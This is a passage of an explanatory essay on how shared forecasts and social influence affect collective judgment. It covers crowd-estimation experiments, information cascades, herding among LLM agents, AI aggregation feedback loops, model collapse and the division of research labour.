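The experiment that found a benefit for the average was much larger. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats, and earned more money for more accurate answers. They gave one estimate alone and then revised it twice. In thirteen groups of forty, everyone was equally connected and saw the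 average estimate of four others. In another thirteen groups, one randomly chosen person was at the centre of the network. The other 39 saw only that person's estimate, while the central person saw the average of theirs. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the equally connected groups, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%, much as one would expect from the Zurich results. But the group mean's error also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the initial guesses, and it fell in twelve of the thirteen groups. The control groups' means didn't improve significantly, so extra time to think doesn't explain the gain.

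If everyone had moved towards the group's mean by the same fraction, the mean would not have changed. It improved because people who were more accurate to begin with revised less, even after Becker and colleagues controlled for how far each person's estimate was from their neighbours' estimates. The three importers who forecast 45, 48 and 60 million tonnes for a harvest of 50 have a mean of 51. If the importer at 48 keeps her forecast and the other two move halfway to the mean, the forecasts become 48, 48 and 55.5, and the new mean is 50.5. If instead the importer at 60 keeps her forecast and the other two move halfway, the mean rises to 52.5. Seeing other people's estimates can therefore improve or worsen the average, depending on who revises least. Among the equally connected groups, the mean improved more on questions where accuracy was more strongly associated with small revisions (a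 correlation of 0.71).

The two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found less diversity and more accurate individuals, and the error of the mean did not rise in either experiment when everyone could see an average of other people's estimates. Becker argues from simulations that the Zurich groups were too few and too small to detect an improvement of the size he found. The questions asked also matter. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends jointly on how centralised the network is and how the first guesses are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which reproduced earlier experimental results with a simple model, called the question of whether social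 influence helps or hurts overall ill-defined, because the answer depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy.

Neither experiment directly tests the problem of the hundred importers, where a published forecast brings in an error from outside the group. The star network comes closest, because nearly everyone in it responds to one person's estimate, and the group did follow that person. When the central person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Over all the questions, the mean did not reliably improve or worsen.

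If forty guessers had been independent and unbiased, their average would have started only about 0.13 standard deviations off, and following one random person should have made it much less accurate. The actual groups started several times further off. Most of their error was shared from the beginning, so following the person at the center of the star network could reduce accuracy much less than in the model with independent errors. An aggregated forecast in that central position would also be a far better guide than a random participant.

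People may also defer less than the model recommends. Among participants whose first revision fell between their own guess and the one they saw, the average move covered 37% of the distance. Four strangers who are each as accurate as the participant should together get a weight of 80%. If the hundred importers were just as reluctant and gave a weight of 0.37 to the website, whose error variance is 4, their individual error variance would be about 40, ten times the lowest they could achieve. But the variance of their average would be 0.94, slightly lower than if the website had published nothing.

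## Information cascades among people and among AI agents

Even if nobody publishes a forecast, a group can lose most of what its members know when people act one after another and see earlier choices. In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those choices, so later choices reveal nothing new. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar one the same year.

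### How a cascade starts

Suppose grain importers decide in turn whether to buy extra grain before a harvest. A bad harvest and a good one are equally likely, and an importer who buys gains as much in a bad year as they lose in a good one. Each importer has a contact whose private report, or signal, is right with probability p, here two thirds. The contacts' errors are independent. Each importer sees the earlier importers' orders but not their signals. For simplicity, orders don't affect the price.

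Ana decides first. Her contact expects a bad harvest, so she buys. Ben can work out Ana's signal from her order. If his own signal agrees, he buys too, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Say Ben buys. Carla now sees two orders, but Ben's is weaker evidence than Ana's because he might have tossed a coin. Together, the orders put the odds of a bad harvest at 2.5 to 1, or 71%. If Carla's contact expects a good harvest, the odds halve to 1.25 to 1, or 56%, and she should still buy. Since she would have bought whatever her contact told her, David learns nothing from her order. He is in the same position she was in, so he should also buy whatever his contact tells him, and so should everyone after him.

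If Ben hadn't bought, his choice would have cancelled Ana's and Carla would have started afresh. But this rarely goes on for long. Each new pair of importers fails to start a cascade with probability p(1 − p), or 2 in 9, so the chance that ten importers pass without one is about 1 in 1,800. A pair starts a correct cascade with probability p(p + 1)/2. Dividing this by the chance that it starts any cascade gives the probability that the queue ends up right:

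p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At p = 2/3 this is 71.4%, so the importers settle on the wrong choice 28.6% of the time. An importer who saw nobody else's orders would be right 66.7% of the time, so watching the others helps a little. But a majority vote among three importers who hadn't seen one another's choices would be right 74% of the time, and a vote among a hundred over 99.9% of the time.

| Accuracy of one signal | Long queue | Vote of 3 | Vote of 100 |
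|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 65% | 98% |
| 66.7% | 71% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 81% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The coin toss has a surprisingly large effect on the queue's accuracy. If everyone in Ben's position followed their own signal instead of tossing a coin, Carla would learn as much from his order as from Ana's, and the queue would be right 80% of the time. Ben's own chance of being right is the same either way.

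In Banerjee's best-known example, as Eyster and Rabin (2010) retell it in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, diners choose between two restaurants, A and B, and everyone starts out 51% confident that A is better. If the first diner has a signal for A, she goes there. If the second has a signal for B, the two signals cancel and the initial 51% breaks the tie, so he also goes to A. Everyone else follows, even if all of them have signals for B.

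A well-informed first mover can make later people less accurate. Suppose Ana's signal is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is right two thirds of the time. Ben should copy her whatever his own signal is, and so should everyone after him, so the whole queue is right 70% of the time. If her signal were right only 65% of the time, Ben would follow his own, Carla would learn from both of them, and the queue would end up right about 76% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that everyone after the second person is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest rather than slightly more.

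A forecast that everyone reads before acting has much the same effect as an accurate Ana. In this example, the forecast would have to be right more than 76% of the time to make up for the information it suppresses.

### What prevents or breaks a cascade

A cascade depends on the first few choices, however many people join it later. If Ana and Ben started the cascade, a thousand orders in a row still amount to odds of only 2.5 to 1 that the harvest will be bad, so a little new evidence can disrupt it. Suppose a newspaper reports good rainfall, and the report is slightly less reliable than a single contact. The odds of a bad harvest fall to a little over 1.25 to 1. The next importer will now buy only if her contact expects a bad harvest, so her decision again reveals what her contact told her.

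Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such public evidence helps when signals are right 75% of the time. Without any, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. With an average of one public signal per thousand people, the probability is 0.86, and with ten it is 0.98. They also describe a possible real case, in which farmers in a New Mexico village started planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. By 1947, 60% of them were growing it, but two years later only 3% were, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

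Public evidence released before anyone has acted can leave some people worse off. If the evidence is weak, they may learn less from it than they lose because the first choices become less informative. Once a cascade has begun, people's choices no longer reveal what they privately know, so new public evidence can only help.

People can also avoid a cascade by reporting probabilities instead of only buying or not buying. If Ana's signal points to a bad harvest, she reports 67%. Ben reports 80% if his signal agrees and 50% if it doesn't, so Carla can work out both signals. Each report then reflects all the evidence so far, so the hundredth importer's report is as good as one based on a pool of a hundred signals. If people rounded to the nearest 5%, a cascade would eventually return, but only once the evidence had reached about 99%. Everyone would then report 100% whatever their own signal was.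 A forecasting website that publishes probabilities is therefore much less vulnerable to cascades than a market where people see only what others bought.

Strong private evidence is another safeguard. No importer's contact can shift the odds by more than 2 to 1, so no single importer can overturn odds of 2.5 to 1. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved that wrong herds can arise if and only if the strength of private signals is bounded in this way. If importers occasionally get overwhelming evidence, perhaps because one of them has walked through the dead fields herself, somebody will eventually act against a mistaken crowd, and the others will infer that she had a good reason. This result concerns the long run, though, so it may not help importers who have to buy grain this autumn.

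Both safeguards work less well if people want different things. Smith and Sørensen (2000) show that people may then stay split between two options forever without learning which is better. An importer with large storage costs might refuse to buy even when she expects a bad harvest, so an observer who doesn't know her costs can't tell what harvest she expects.

### Counting the same evidence twice

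In all these models, people know that others are copying. Carla recognises that the tenth order in a cascade adds no information to the first two. Eyster and Rabin study people who neglect this and treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only the chooser's own evidence. A diner who makes this mistake and sees a hundred people go to restaurant A believes she has seen a hundred signals for it, when the true number may be two.

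This error can mislead importers even when they report probabilities. Suppose the harvest will be bad, but Ana's and Ben's contacts expect a good one, while everyone else's contacts expect a bad one. Ana reports a 33% chance of a bad harvest and Ben reports 20%. Carla treats these as independent opinions, which counts Ana's signal twice, then adds her own signal and also reports 20%. David counts Ana's signal four times and Ben's twice, and he reports 6%. The next importer, Elena, reports 0.4%, although three of the five signals so far point to a bad harvest and the correct probability is 67%. The weight on Ana's signal doubles with every further report, so later evidence never outweighs it.

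Eyster and Rabin simulated a setting in which people report their exact beliefs and some have very strong evidence. Rational people would always reach the truth in this setting, but naive people became fully confident in the wrong answer 11% of the time. In other settings, rational people can also be wrong together, but their confidence matches their accuracy, so when they are 99% confident, they are right 99% of the time. The importers in a rational cascade are only 71% confident before they consider their own signals. A single piece of public evidence is also much less likely to break a naive herd, because its members are so confident. In one version of the model, naive people do worse on average than if they had ignored everyone else.

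Combining overlapping reports correctly can require subtracting one of them, which can look odd. Suppose an analyst reports 67%, and two others, who have read her report and each have one agreeing signal of their own, both report 80%. Someone who treats the three reports as independent will conclude 97%, but the three signals behind them justify only 89%. Both 80% reports already include the first analyst's signal, so a reader who adds the evidence from those two has to subtract hers once. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) summarise a general result by Eyster and Rabin that rational people should limit their imitation in virtually all settings, and often should move away from some of the earlier choices. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin consider it unrealistic to expect people to correct fully for the overlap.

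In a simple case, most people avoid counting the same information twice. In Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker's *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, participants took turns estimating the sum of everyone's private signals so far. The right method was to add one's own signal to the latest estimate and ignore the earlier ones. About 75% did so, and the other 25% caused too much imitation but only mild losses. Avoiding double-counting is harder with published forecasts, because readers rarely know which forecasters have read each other's work.

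### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the basic model with two urns. They chose one urn at random and privately showed each participant one ball drawn from it. Participants then guessed in turn which urn it was and earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses agreed, later participants often followed them even if their own draws favored the other urn. Rational cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them.

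Other economists doubted that people reason as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found in their own experiment that the rule "follow your own signal" explained choices much better than rational updating did. Anderson and Holt's participants also went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own draw contradicted it.

Such exceptions have little effect in a sequence of six people, the length Anderson and Holt used, but a large effect in a longer one. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, with draws that were right either five ninths or two thirds of the time. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences but lasted to the end in only 25, whereas the standard model predicts that nearly every sequence will settle into one permanent cascade. Sequences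 of 40 people with the more accurate draws averaged 3.7 cascades each.

Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had a draw that contradicted the crowd, so a break was usually informative. More than 21% of broken wrong cascades were followed by a correct one, while fewer than 6% of broken correct cascades were followed by a wrong one, so cascades tended to improve as the sequence went on. In ties, participants followed their own draw 85% of the time, whereas the standard model assumes they toss a coin.

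This stubbornness makes the individual less accurate. Carla, with her contrary signal, would be right 44% of the time if she refused to buy and 56% of the time if she copied. But her refusal would show everyone after her what her contact had said. People's reluctance to defer fully had a similar benefit in the experiments on numerical estimates, and a population would lose that benefit if everyone always made the individually best choice.

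### Song charts made by people and by AI agents

AI agents might be more easily swayed by others than people are. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. In the original experiment, participants listened to songs by unknown bands and decided which to download. Salganik and colleagues divided them into separate "worlds" with the same 48 songs. Participants in the influence worlds saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, while those in the independent worlds didn't see what others had downloaded.

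All the worlds started with zero downloads, so any large differences between the influence worlds had to come from chance and from people's responses to it. Popular songs became more popular, and different songs did well in different worlds. The effect was stronger when the website listed songs in order of downloads than when it scattered them over a grid.

Hashemi and colleagues gave 48 newly generated songs, as titles and lyrics without sound, to agents based on 13 language models. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. Each agent first picked four songs from the list of titles, then read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models. In the eight weak-influence worlds, agents saw the number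 of earlier recommendations beside each title, and the titles were in random order. In the eight strong-influence worlds, agents also saw these numbers, but the titles were sorted by them.

The main measure was how far each song's share of recommendations moved from its share in the independent world. If qᵢ is song i's independent share and pᵢ its share in an influence world, the divergence is

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

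The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. If all songs had started out equally popular and half of them ended up with all the recommendations, split equally among them, it would be 0.69, using natural logarithms. Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times as large as among the Music Lab participants under weak influence and four times as large under strong influence.

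Sorting the list increased the agents' divergence in 12 of the 13 models, so the smaller ratio under strong influence doesn't mean that sorting made them more independent. The ratio is smaller because people's divergence rose much more. This may be because people tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when it was in random order, while most of the models had little or no such tendency. The comparison under weak influence, where position carried no information about popularity, is therefore a cleaner test of how people and agents respond to the counts.

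Hashemi and colleagues also measured how well a song's independent share and the first 30 choices in its world each predicted its final popularity. The table gives the correlations.

| Population | Independent share, weak influence | First 30 choosers, weak influence | Independent share, strong influence | First 30 choosers, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Lab participants | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
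| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents practically determined the chart in the worlds of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the agents' independent preferences hardly mattered. Herding is only part of the reason early choices predicted the chart so well. Agents running the same model have similar tastes, so the first 30 would somewhat resemble the rest even if no agent saw the counts. But without influence, the independent shares should predict the chart better than the first 30 choices do, since they come from 1,440 agents, whereas under strong influence they predicted it worse for all 13 models.

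People's charts also recovered in 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, where downloads were closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the world's history than in the first. Under weak influence, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among AI agents, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A longer run might still have corrected the AI agents' charts.

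More capable models herded less. Models that reason before answering diverged from their independent choices less than half as far as the other models under weak influence, and less than a third as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.55 under weak influence and −0.85 under strong influence. The best models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are well behind today's, so current agents may herd even less. However, the worlds of less susceptible models did not reliably self-correct.

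Giving agents more evidence of their own also helped. When they could read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. With only four, agents might never read a song that nobody had recommended. An AI agent that buys grain after checking a few popular sources has the same problem, because it never tests good sources that few others use.

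The comparison with people is only rough. The human participants heard music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded what they liked, while the agents read lyrics, had to pick four songs and made recommendations. People would have to do the agents' task to show how much of the gap comes from these differences. Each AI population also ran on a single model, and a mixture of models might break cascades more often because its members would disagree more.

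Most importantly for forecasting, the song choices had no correct answer. An agent that recommends a popular song isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the count is some evidence of what others will like. The divergence therefore measures how much agents changed their choices, not how much accuracy they lost. Hashemi and colleagues also review experiments in which answers could be wrong. In one by Qu, Fu and Hu, wrong peers caused more harmful changes in models' answers than correct peers caused helpful ones. Hussain and Nielbo studied 23 models and found that methods for making them resist wrong peers generally also made them less responsive to correct ones.

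Developers may at least be able to predict cascades among agents. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small model. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. The researchers first put this question to a single agent 200 times for each combination of accounts followed and accounts that had shared the post. From its answers, they could predict how far a post would spread in the full network and how many initial sharers it needed to take off.

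The prediction failed when it was based only on the fraction of accounts that had shared the post. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, an agent almost never did, but when 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The content made a large difference in small groups too. When one of three accounts had shared a post, the agent passed on a statement supporting gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. A developer would therefore have to repeat the measurements for the kind of content the agents will see.

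## What happens when the aggregator learns from people who rely on it

The ministry's analyst raised her estimate from 30% to 55% after reading a published forecast. Suppose an AI system produced that forecast, the analyst publishes her 55% estimate in a briefing, and the developer trains the system's next version on the briefing. The new version learns partly from the old version's answer, which now appears under the ministry's name. The cycle repeats when the analyst consults the new version and publishes again.

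### A model of the loop

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI system to the statistician Morris DeGroot's standard 1974 model of how opinions spread. In DeGroot's model, everyone starts with one private estimate. In each round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of their own and other people's beliefs. The weights, collected in a trust matrix, never change. If everyone influences everyone else at least indirectly, all beliefs eventually settle on the same number, the consensus.

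The AI system averages people's current beliefs, using training weights that determine how much each group counts. These weights may be unequal because some groups write more online or because a developer adjusts the data. Once the system exists, two rules describe each round:

next belief = (1 − β) × weighted average of people's beliefs + β × AI output

next AI output = ρ × current AI output + (1 − ρ) × training average of people's beliefs

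Here β is how much a person relies on the AI system, and ρ is the share of its old output that the system keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. The system's first output is the training average of the original estimates. After that, it learns only from people's overall beliefs, which already reflect conversation and the system's earlier answers.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the damage by the learning gap, which is the distance between the final consensus and the simple average of the original estimates. That average is efficient here because everyone's evidence is unbiased and equally good.

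### Two groups with unequal influence

Suppose coastal and inland grain importers are equally numerous and have equally good contacts. The coastal importers' estimates of the harvest average 60 million tonnes and the inland importers' average 40 million, so the efficient estimate is 50 million. Coastal importers give their own group a weight of 0.9 and the inland group 0.1. Inland importers give their own group 0.7 and the coastal group 0.3.

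Without an AI system, the consensus is 55. The coastal group's influence on it is 0.75 instead of the efficient 0.5, because inland importers listen to the coastal group three times as much as the coastal group listens to them.

We now add an AI system with equal training weights and a reliance of 0.5 in both groups. Its first output is 50, the efficient estimate. Meanwhile, the importers have talked to one another, and their beliefs have moved to 58 and 46, which average 52. If the system updates very fast, its next output is 52. That output reflects the coastal group's excess influence in those conversations and passes some of that influence back to the importers. The consensus ends up at 51.9, which is much better than 55 but worse than the system's first output.

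Acemoglu and colleagues derive a formula for the consensus in any network. In this example, if a is the training weight on the coastal group, that group's final influence is

(a + (6/7)(1 − ρ)(1 + a)) / (3 − 2ρ).

| Training weight on the coastal group | Its influence, very fast updating | Its influence, very slow updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
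| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Slow updating preserves whatever the system learned first, which is ideal if the training weights were right but harmful if they were wrong. With a training weight of 0.9, the slow system therefore does more damage than the fast one. A training weight of 0.75 makes no difference at any updating speed, because it matches the influence the coastal group already had.

The result also depends on who uses the system. Suppose inland importers still have a reliance of 0.5, but coastal importers hardly use the system (0.01). With equal training weights and very fast updating, coastal influence is about 0.75, the same as without the system. If coastal importers rely on it and inland importers hardly do, coastal influence is 0.58.

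### Why fast updating makes improvement fragile

A developer rarely knows who listens to whom, or how much each group relies on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that reduce the learning gap in every plausible environment. In their setup, the majority is π times as large as the minority, and links within a group are h times as likely as links between groups. Each group's reliance can take any value between 0 and 1, and h can take any value in a range whose lower limit is above 2π and whose upper limit is above 20π.

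Under these conditions, they prove that ρ has a threshold of at least one half. If ρ is below the threshold and the system updates fast, no range of training weights improves learning in every environment, but some range does if ρ is above it.

For a majority twice the size of the minority and h between 5 and 41, their formulas give a threshold of about 0.98, so the system could replace only about 2% of its output per round. The threshold is this high because different patterns of reliance call for opposite training weights. At h = 41 and with nearly instant updating, if the majority ignores the system, the training weight on the majority's beliefs has to be below 0.09, or the system mainly carries those beliefs to the minority. If the majority follows the system almost completely and the minority ignores it, the weight has to be above 0.92, or the minority's views take over. With very slow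 updating, any weight between 0.58 and 0.75 works in all the environments.

This result depends on the developer not knowing the environment, as well as on fast updating. Acemoglu and colleagues show that for any single environment the developer knows, some training weights improve learning even if updating is fast. But giving the minority extra weight does not always help. When both groups rely on the system equally and only a little, it helps at moderate levels of segregation and hurts at low and high levels.

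An aggregator counts as fast or slow relative to how often people exchange opinions. A model that learns only from an annual training run may count as slow, while one that searches the web can pick up opinions within hours after people post them.

### One global system or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global aggregator with local ones that each specialise in a topic. Suppose only coastal importers have evidence about stocks in the ports, and only inland importers have evidence about the soil. On each topic, the informed group starts at the right answer, which the model sets to 1, and the uninformed group starts at 0. Each local aggregator learns only from the group informed about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does.

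Under a global system, the consensus on port stocks equals the coastal group's influence, x, and the learning gap is 1 − x. On soil, the consensus equals the inland group's influence, 1 − x, so the gap is x. The two gaps always add up to 1, as they do without any AI system. Local systems make both gaps smaller than they are without AI, so the local gaps add up to less than 1. A global system must then do worse than the local ones on at least one topic.

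The table gives the gaps for the importers under very fast updating. The global system has equal training weights and a reliance of 0.5 everywhere. Each local system has a reliance of 0.5 in the informed group and 0.2 in the other.

| System | Gap on port stocks | Gap on soil |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One global system | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Two local systems | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The theorem depends on two strong assumptions. First, the global system uses the same training weights for every topic. A large language model might learn to give more weight to dock workers on port stocks and to farmers on soil, and the theorem doesn't cover such a system. Second, people who know nothing about a topic start at zero and average that zero in as if it were evidence. If they kept quiet instead, much of the problem would disappear. The result is therefore a better argument for specialised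 training weights than against using a single large system.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody in the model receives new evidence after the first round, so fast updating has a drawback and no possible benefit. A real forecasting system that kept 98% of its old output might still predict a good harvest weeks after a drought began. The theorem shows a real drawback of fast updating, but developers can't use it to determine how fast to update.

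People in the model also rely on the AI system to the same extent however badly it performs, and they never discount an answer that just repeats what they said last week. They put a fixed amount of effort into gathering evidence, although a good AI system may lead people to stop gathering it. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates this possibility.

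Finally, the learning gap measures distance from the average estimate, so it can be zero even if everyone shares the same bias.

Other models of the loop give different results about retraining speed. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models the size of errors, which can grow as people reshare them. Errors die out only if a single amplification factor is below one. In the basic equations, which leave out any filtering of AI output, whether it is below one depends on how strongly resharing magnifies errors, how much people verify and how much of their information comes from AI. The speed of retraining affects how quickly errors grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens.

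### Lock-in despite new evidence

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which new evidence keeps arriving. Each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, combines the measurements with the AI system's latest estimate, and reports the result to the system. The system combines everyone's reports and outputs a new estimate. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier reports, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

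Let λ₁ be the system's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the system, where a trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With N − 1 users, beliefs converge to the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1,

and otherwise they converge to a false value with growing confidence. Suppose there are 100 users and both kinds of trust are 0.11. The product is 1.21, so each trip from the users to the system and back multiplies the weight of existing beliefs by 1.21. After fifty trips, it has grown almost 14,000-fold. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate and soon hardly matter. If both kinds of trust are 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the echo fades and new measurements eventually correct the group.

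Having millions of users doesn't necessarily meet the condition, because trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues point out. They also mention fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on users as forces against lock-in. Forecasting has a further safeguard. Many questions resolve within months, so developers can train or test a system on actual outcomes, which don't depend on how often a forecast is repeated. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2060 can't yet be checked this way.

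Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents based on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small and now outdated model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" running on the same model read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the agents then revised theirs. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic the average had started close to 0.5, so averaging with equal weights would have produced a moderate consensus. The language model must have shifted the opinions when it combined or revised them. The agents were told to treat the authority as an expert and received no new evidence, so the simulation shows that lock-in can happen but is weak evidence of how likely it is among people.

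Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other changes, all six diversity measures showed a decline after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

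They call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human writing, and people may start using it for different tasks. The measure also depends on which topics people write about, so diversity could fall without anyone's beliefs becoming more alike or less accurate.

### Model collapse and its remedy

A related loop involves only models. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on text that the previous generation had produced. The models gradually lost information about the original human writing, starting with rare content. This effect became known as model collapse.

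Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, attributes the loss of rare words to sampling. A word that makes up one in 30,000 words of the training text has a 37% chance of not appearing in a new sample of 30,000 words. A model trained on a sample without the word can't produce it. Le trained simple models of word sequences on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on their own output. After twelve generations, the training text contained 20% of the rare words it had started with. When 10% of each generation's text was fresh human writing, 49% of the rare words survived, and when 30% was, 75% survived.

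Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the original experiment was unrealistic because each generation's output replaced the earlier data. When they added AI-generated data to the original human data instead, the models didn't collapse. Le's test had a similar result. Word-sequence models that kept all past text lost no rare words, but they predicted unseen human text somewhat worse than the first generation did. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think that accumulating data only delays collapse and that models may need fresh human data in every generation.

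A model that keeps the original data also can't learn from it what has changed since. To study this, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and let some of them move between generations of a small language model. The model learned where they lived from a mixture of 30% fresh statements and 70% output from the previous generation. In one design, each generation started from the same pretrained model; in the other, it started from the previous generation's weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. The table shows how often the models named the right city or one where the person used to live.

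| Chance that a person moves, per generation | Restarted: right | Restarted: outdated | Inherited: right | Inherited: outdated | Only fresh text: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When nobody moved, the models that inherited weights did best, outperforming even those that read only fresh text, because they accumulated facts over the generations. When people moved often, the models that inherited weights gave many more outdated answers than the restarted models, but also more right ones. Models that learned only from fresh text were about equally accurate however often people moved.

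## How a shared forecast affects the division of research effort

A shared forecast can influence what people investigate as well as what they believe. Suppose an AI system gives one method of finding a molecule's structure a 50% chance of success and a second method 30%. If every chemist who reads the forecast chooses the first method, nobody will be working on the second if the first fails.

Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrated the problem with an invented example from the history of chemistry. On the morning of 23 April 1787, the evidence favours the old theory, in which burning things release a substance called phlogiston, over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the two numbers. If all chemists work on whichever theory is ahead, the whole profession switches theories because of a change of two percentage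 points. A ruler who could assign chemists to theories would always keep some working on each when the two were nearly equal.

### How to divide fifty chemists

For his main model, Kitcher supposed that a method's chance of success depends on the number of people using it:

p(1 − e^(−kn)).

Here n is the number of chemists using the method, p is its chance of success with unlimited staff, and k is how quickly extra chemists help. The first few add the most. To keep the algebra simple, he assumed that at most one of the two methods can succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With N chemists in total, it is highest when one more chemist would add equally much to either method, which happens at

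n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

Say the better method has p₁ = 0.5, the other has p₂ = 0.3, k is 0.1 and there are 50 chemists. The formula gives 27.6, so 28 chemists should use the better method and 22 the other.

| Chemists on the better method | Chemists on the other method | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 33 | 17 | 0.73 |
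| 28 | 22 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.30 |

Moving five chemists to the other method achieves nearly half of the possible gain, because the fiftieth chemist on the better method raises its chance of success by only about 0.04 percentage points, while the first chemist on the other method adds 2.9 points. The result doesn't depend on the assumption that at most one method works. If the two succeeded or failed independently, the 28/22 split would still give a 0.61 probability of success.

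Dividing the work also protects the community if the forecast is wrong. Suppose the AI system has mixed up the two methods, so that the one it favours has a p of 0.3 and the other 0.5. Fifty chemists who all chose the favoured method would succeed with probability 0.30. If they had used the same mistaken forecast to split 28/22, their chance would be 0.73, almost as high as with a correct forecast.

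Small communities should sometimes put all their effort into one method. By Kitcher's formula, a split is worthwhile only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. With five chemists instead of fifty, kN is 0.5 and the difference in logarithms is 0.51, so all five should use the better method.

### Believing a forecast and acting on it

All fifty chemists can fully accept the forecast and still split 28/22. In fact, they need to agree on the two probabilities to calculate that split. Philosophers of science distinguish believing a theory from pursuing it, which means doing research to develop or apply it. Deferring to the forecast about what to believe harms the division of labour only if people then work on whichever theory they think is more likely to be true.

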